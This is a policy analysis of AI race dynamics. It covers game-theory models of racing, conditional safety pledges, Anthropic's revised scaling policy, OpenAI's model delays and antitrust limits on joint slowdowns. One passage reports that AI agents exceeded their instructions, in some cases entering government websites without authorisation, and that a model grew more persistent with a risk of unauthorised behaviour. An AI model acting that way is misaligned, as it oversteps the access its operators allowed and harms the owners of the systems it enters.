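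*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that firms may race however large the catastrophe would be. It assumes that the winner gains a sizeable advantage, so the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. The two-firm example shows one way this could happen. If the rival is certain to break the pledge, a firm faces the risk of disaster whatever it does. When the loss from disaster is 5, the firm's payoff is −3 if it keeps the pledge and 1 if it breaks it. When the loss is 50, the payoffs are −48 and −44, so the firm still does better by 4 if it breaks the pledge.

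### How other models reach their results

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care builds a powerful AI first. The less careful the winner was, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

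Armstrong and colleagues represent rivalry by a number they call enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind if another team wins safely, and at 1 it considers that as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a level of care equal to

*μ* / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity, *n* is the number of teams and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

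| | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams | 60% | 80% |

In the model, more information can increase the danger. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn each other's skill, because a team that finds its rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions in order to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh found that openness helps, which is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result because the two models make different assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only increases the pressure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival speed up and respond. This suggests that the accord's signatories would benefit more from comparing auditors' findings on safety controls than from revealing how close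 each company is to its next model.

Neither model includes a pledge. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds one to a model of a race in which careful developers pay more and move more slowly. It simulates a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy more successful ones. In the main example, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but may lose everything in a disaster.

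When the chance of disaster is below about 33%, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above about 78%, self-interest is enough to make them careful. In between, they would all do better if everyone were careful, but self-interest leads them to be careless.

Han and colleagues let each pair of developers agree to be careful, with a penalty that slowed down anyone who broke the agreement. Carelessness became less common in the middle range. Below 33%, developers who wanted to take risks declined to sign, so the pledge did not discourage risks that benefited the group. But when the punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then cheated.

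These results favour pledges, but they depend on assumptions that the accord doesn't meet. Developers in the model always notice a breach, and the penalty affects the race directly. The model also leaves out harm to the public. *To regulate or not* (2019), the earlier paper that introduced this race, describes the risk as "personal" to the careless developer. If other people also suffered, fewer risks would be worth taking.

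| Model | What a rival can do about carelessness | Who bears the disaster | When firms are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, because each team chooses once | All the teams | Few teams, little enmity, skill matters most |
| Han and colleagues | Slow down a developer that broke its pledge | The careless developer | Punishment is cheap and effective, or disaster is very likely |
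| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Resume racing | Both firms | The risk is high and firms can see each other's progress |

Nobody has estimated these models' parameters from the conduct of real AI companies, so the models can't show whether the accord will last. They do help identify the facts that would matter most, such as whether the companies think a disaster would ruin them too and how soon they would discover that a rival had broken the accord.

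### Pledges that depend on rivals

A firm that fears being undercut can make a *conditional pledge*, which binds it only while its rivals keep comparable promises. In the first two-firm example, a firm does worst, earning 2, when it keeps the pledge and its rival doesn't. With a conditional pledge, that loss lasts only until the firm notices that its rival has stopped complying, so firms should be more willing to sign demanding terms.

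In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

The full text in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter than the sentence suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It can then lower its safeguards only in the area concerned, such as biological or cybersecurity risks, and only if it:

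- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- announces the change publicly,
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Even with these limits, one careless company could lower standards across the industry. Suppose five companies have safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and a sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. If all five had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 41 and remain more protective than the sixth. The sixth would then lose most of its advantage and might drop to 20, which would allow the others to drop to 21.

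The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would apply it to its own decision. Once a dangerous system is available to everyone, a second one may add little risk, and a third even less. Each decision could therefore meet the condition even if the five companies together made the world considerably more dangerous. The promise to announce a change is more useful to the public, but every company with a similar clause would also learn from the announcement that its own condition had been met.

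Mistaken suspicions can set off the same process. Suppose a company has five rivals and its pledge lapses if any of them cheats. If it wrongly suspects each rival in 2% of quarters, there is a 33% chance it will abandon the pledge within a year even though nobody has cheated. Demanding rigorous proof, as OpenAI does, reduces such mistakes but leaves a company that has been undercut at a disadvantage for longer.

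OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, not only those that have made a pledge. If all six of the accord's signatories had such a clause, they could keep their promises to each other and still lower their safeguards in response to a release by a Chinese laboratory that never signed.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised that, whatever anyone else did, it would pause development and deployment if its models reached a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards.

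On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the stricter measures alone, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

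Anthropic (2026) gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It said it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. It also said governments had done less about safety than it had hoped, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single firm, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

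The new policy does contain promises to delay, but they depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
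| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is probably also when the public would most want one.

Without evidence about competitors' safeguards, OpenAI's pledge remains in force but Anthropic's doesn't apply. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it confirms that a rival lacks them, whereas Anthropic has to match its competitors' safety only once it has strong evidence that all of them are safe. Companies reveal so little about their safeguards that such evidence will often be missing.

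Anthropic still promises to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an April revision of the policy makes clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026). But a company can do that without a policy. The 2023 version was valuable because it could require the company to pause even if it didn't want to.

The change isn't clearly a breach of what Anthropic promised governments at Seoul, because that text let each company set its own thresholds. But Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz thought this explanation left a lot out but didn't seem wrong.

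Anthropic's reversal shows how easily a firm can withdraw such a promise. The company announced the change and published the new text, so nobody had to detect it. Because the policy was voluntary, critics could hurt the company's reputation but could not make it restore the promise.

### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is the best evidence that companies sometimes choose caution despite competition. In early August, the company slowed work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*,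 2026).

OpenAI did this without any sign that its main rival, Anthropic, would follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that days earlier Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were expected to go public, so a delay could have been expensive.

In September, the company went further and paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September, the day before the White House lunch, it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh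 that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

In the first two-firm example, a company in OpenAI's position would have released the model, but the example may have the wrong numbers. If a model is likely to break into other people's computers, its developer can expect lawsuits, lost customers and angry officials. Suppose these lower a careless firm's payoff by 5. If the rival keeps the pledge, a firm then earns 9 instead of 14 by breaking it, and 10 by keeping it. If the rival breaks the pledge, the firm earns 1 instead of 6 by breaking it too, and 2 by keeping it. The firm therefore does better by keeping the pledge whatever the rival does.

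On this explanation, OpenAI would have held back the model even without a pledge. OpenAI announced the delay a day before anyone signed the accord, so the accord can't have caused it. The company may have wanted to look responsible in front of the president, but its restraint had begun almost two months earlier.

OpenAI's own published promises are more likely to have influenced the pause. Its framework requires extra safeguards during development, not only before release, for a model whose abilities reach the level it calls "Critical". According to Axios, OpenAI had found that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote at the time that the company had "always said" it would act if a model's abilities outpaced safety work. An executive might say that about a decision made for other reasons, but the pause matches what the framework had required since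 2025.

OpenAI delayed specific models after finding specific faults, whereas Anthropic withdrew an open-ended promise whose future burden it could not predict. This difference makes OpenAI's restraint and Anthropic's reversal less contradictory than they seem. In a close race, companies may be able to keep a commitment to delay a model over a specific fault, but not an open-ended promise.

### An endorser that is also a competitor

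A company that publicly backs a pledge has more to lose by breaking it than an ordinary signatory does. In the first two-firm example, suppose the endorser would lose respect worth 5 if it broke the pledge. Breaking it alone would bring a profit of 14, or 9 after that loss, while keeping it would bring 10, so the endorser would keep it. But if a breakthrough raised the lone breaker's profit to 20, the endorser would get 15 by breaking the pledge, and the loss of respect would no longer be enough to deter it.

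Rivals can anticipate this. They may also suspect the endorser's motives, since a lagging company gains from slowing the leaders, and a leader gains from rules that keep others from catching up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's September 2026 call for the industry to pace its progress, but that critics warned government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

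Anthropic's policy is the best example of how a competitor's endorsement of safety measures can outlast its own commitment to them. The company hoped in 2023 to start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Its example seems to have influenced rivals while the safeguards were manageable, although all three companies also faced pressure from governments. In 2026, Anthropic still recommended the strictest measures to the industry but would no longer promise to follow them on its own.

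Other companies don't seem to have followed Anthropic's retreat. OpenAI had adopted its conditional clause ten months before Anthropic changed its policy, and six months after the change, OpenAI was pausing its own work. A leading firm's reversal may therefore matter less to rivals than the dangers they find in their own models.

Meta's backing of the accord has not yet faced a comparable test. Internal checks and an auditor cost a large company little and don't require it to give up a lead. A harder test would come if Meta's auditor found a serious fault just before an important release. If Meta released the model anyway and kept the finding to itself, the other signatories might never know. If they did find out, each would have an excuse to do the same.

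Nvidia's interests are different because it sells chips to competing AI developers. It has little to gain if one developer undercuts another, so its support for safety checks should hold even when they compete closely. But it would probably lose sales if they all trained fewer models. Jensen Huang's endorsement of a pledge to check models is therefore more reliable than Mark Zuckerberg's, but Huang is less likely than Zuckerberg to endorse a pledge to slow down.

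In June, OpenAI published a proposal saying that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments" (reproduced in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI predicted that AI systems that help build better AI will increase competitive pressure, and argued that the pace of development should not be left to any one company. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that fail its tests. Both companies still signed the accord in September, perhaps because it was the only national arrangement available.

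### How antitrust law limits a joint slowdown

Companies that want to slow down together also have to consider the Sherman Act, an 1890 US law that forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule an agreement to restrict output illegal without asking whether it did any good. Companies can face criminal charges, and customers who win a lawsuit can recover three times their losses. The law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, as OpenAI did.

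Under antitrust law, a safety motive is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument. They could reply that their agreement concerned product safety rather than price, but the law on a joint pause is unsettled, and few executives would want to test it in court.

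The government has reason to be suspicious of companies that agree to hold back a technology. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An agreement among competitors to hold back a technology can harm the public as easily as protect it, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which it will do.

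White House approval might not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up prices argued that federal officials had known about and supported their scheme. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity without authorisation from Congress. Trump's signature on the accord would be no better a defence if the companies used their regular meetings to agree when to release their models.

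Conditional pledges can create legal risk. A company can lawfully announce its own policy and watch what its competitors do. But if several chief executives each say publicly that they will slow down if the others do, and then all slow down, a court might infer that they had reached an agreement. Clearer conditions help the companies coordinate, but they also make the pledges look more like a contract.

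The accord mostly avoids these problems because each signatory promises to check its own controls, which doesn't limit anyone's output. Competitors can also generally work on common safety standards, as long as they don't use them to exclude rivals or fix prices, and they can jointly ask the government for a law. Antitrust law therefore makes it easier for an industry intermediary to collect promises about procedures than promises of restraint, whatever the companies prefer.

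The Defense Production Act offers one possible way around this. It lets a president approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for national defence, and it gives companies that act under them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A president would have to find that AI posed a direct threat to national defence, and officials would have to chair the meetings at which the companies developed the agreement. The government would then do much of the work that the White House reportedly left to Zuckerberg and Huang.
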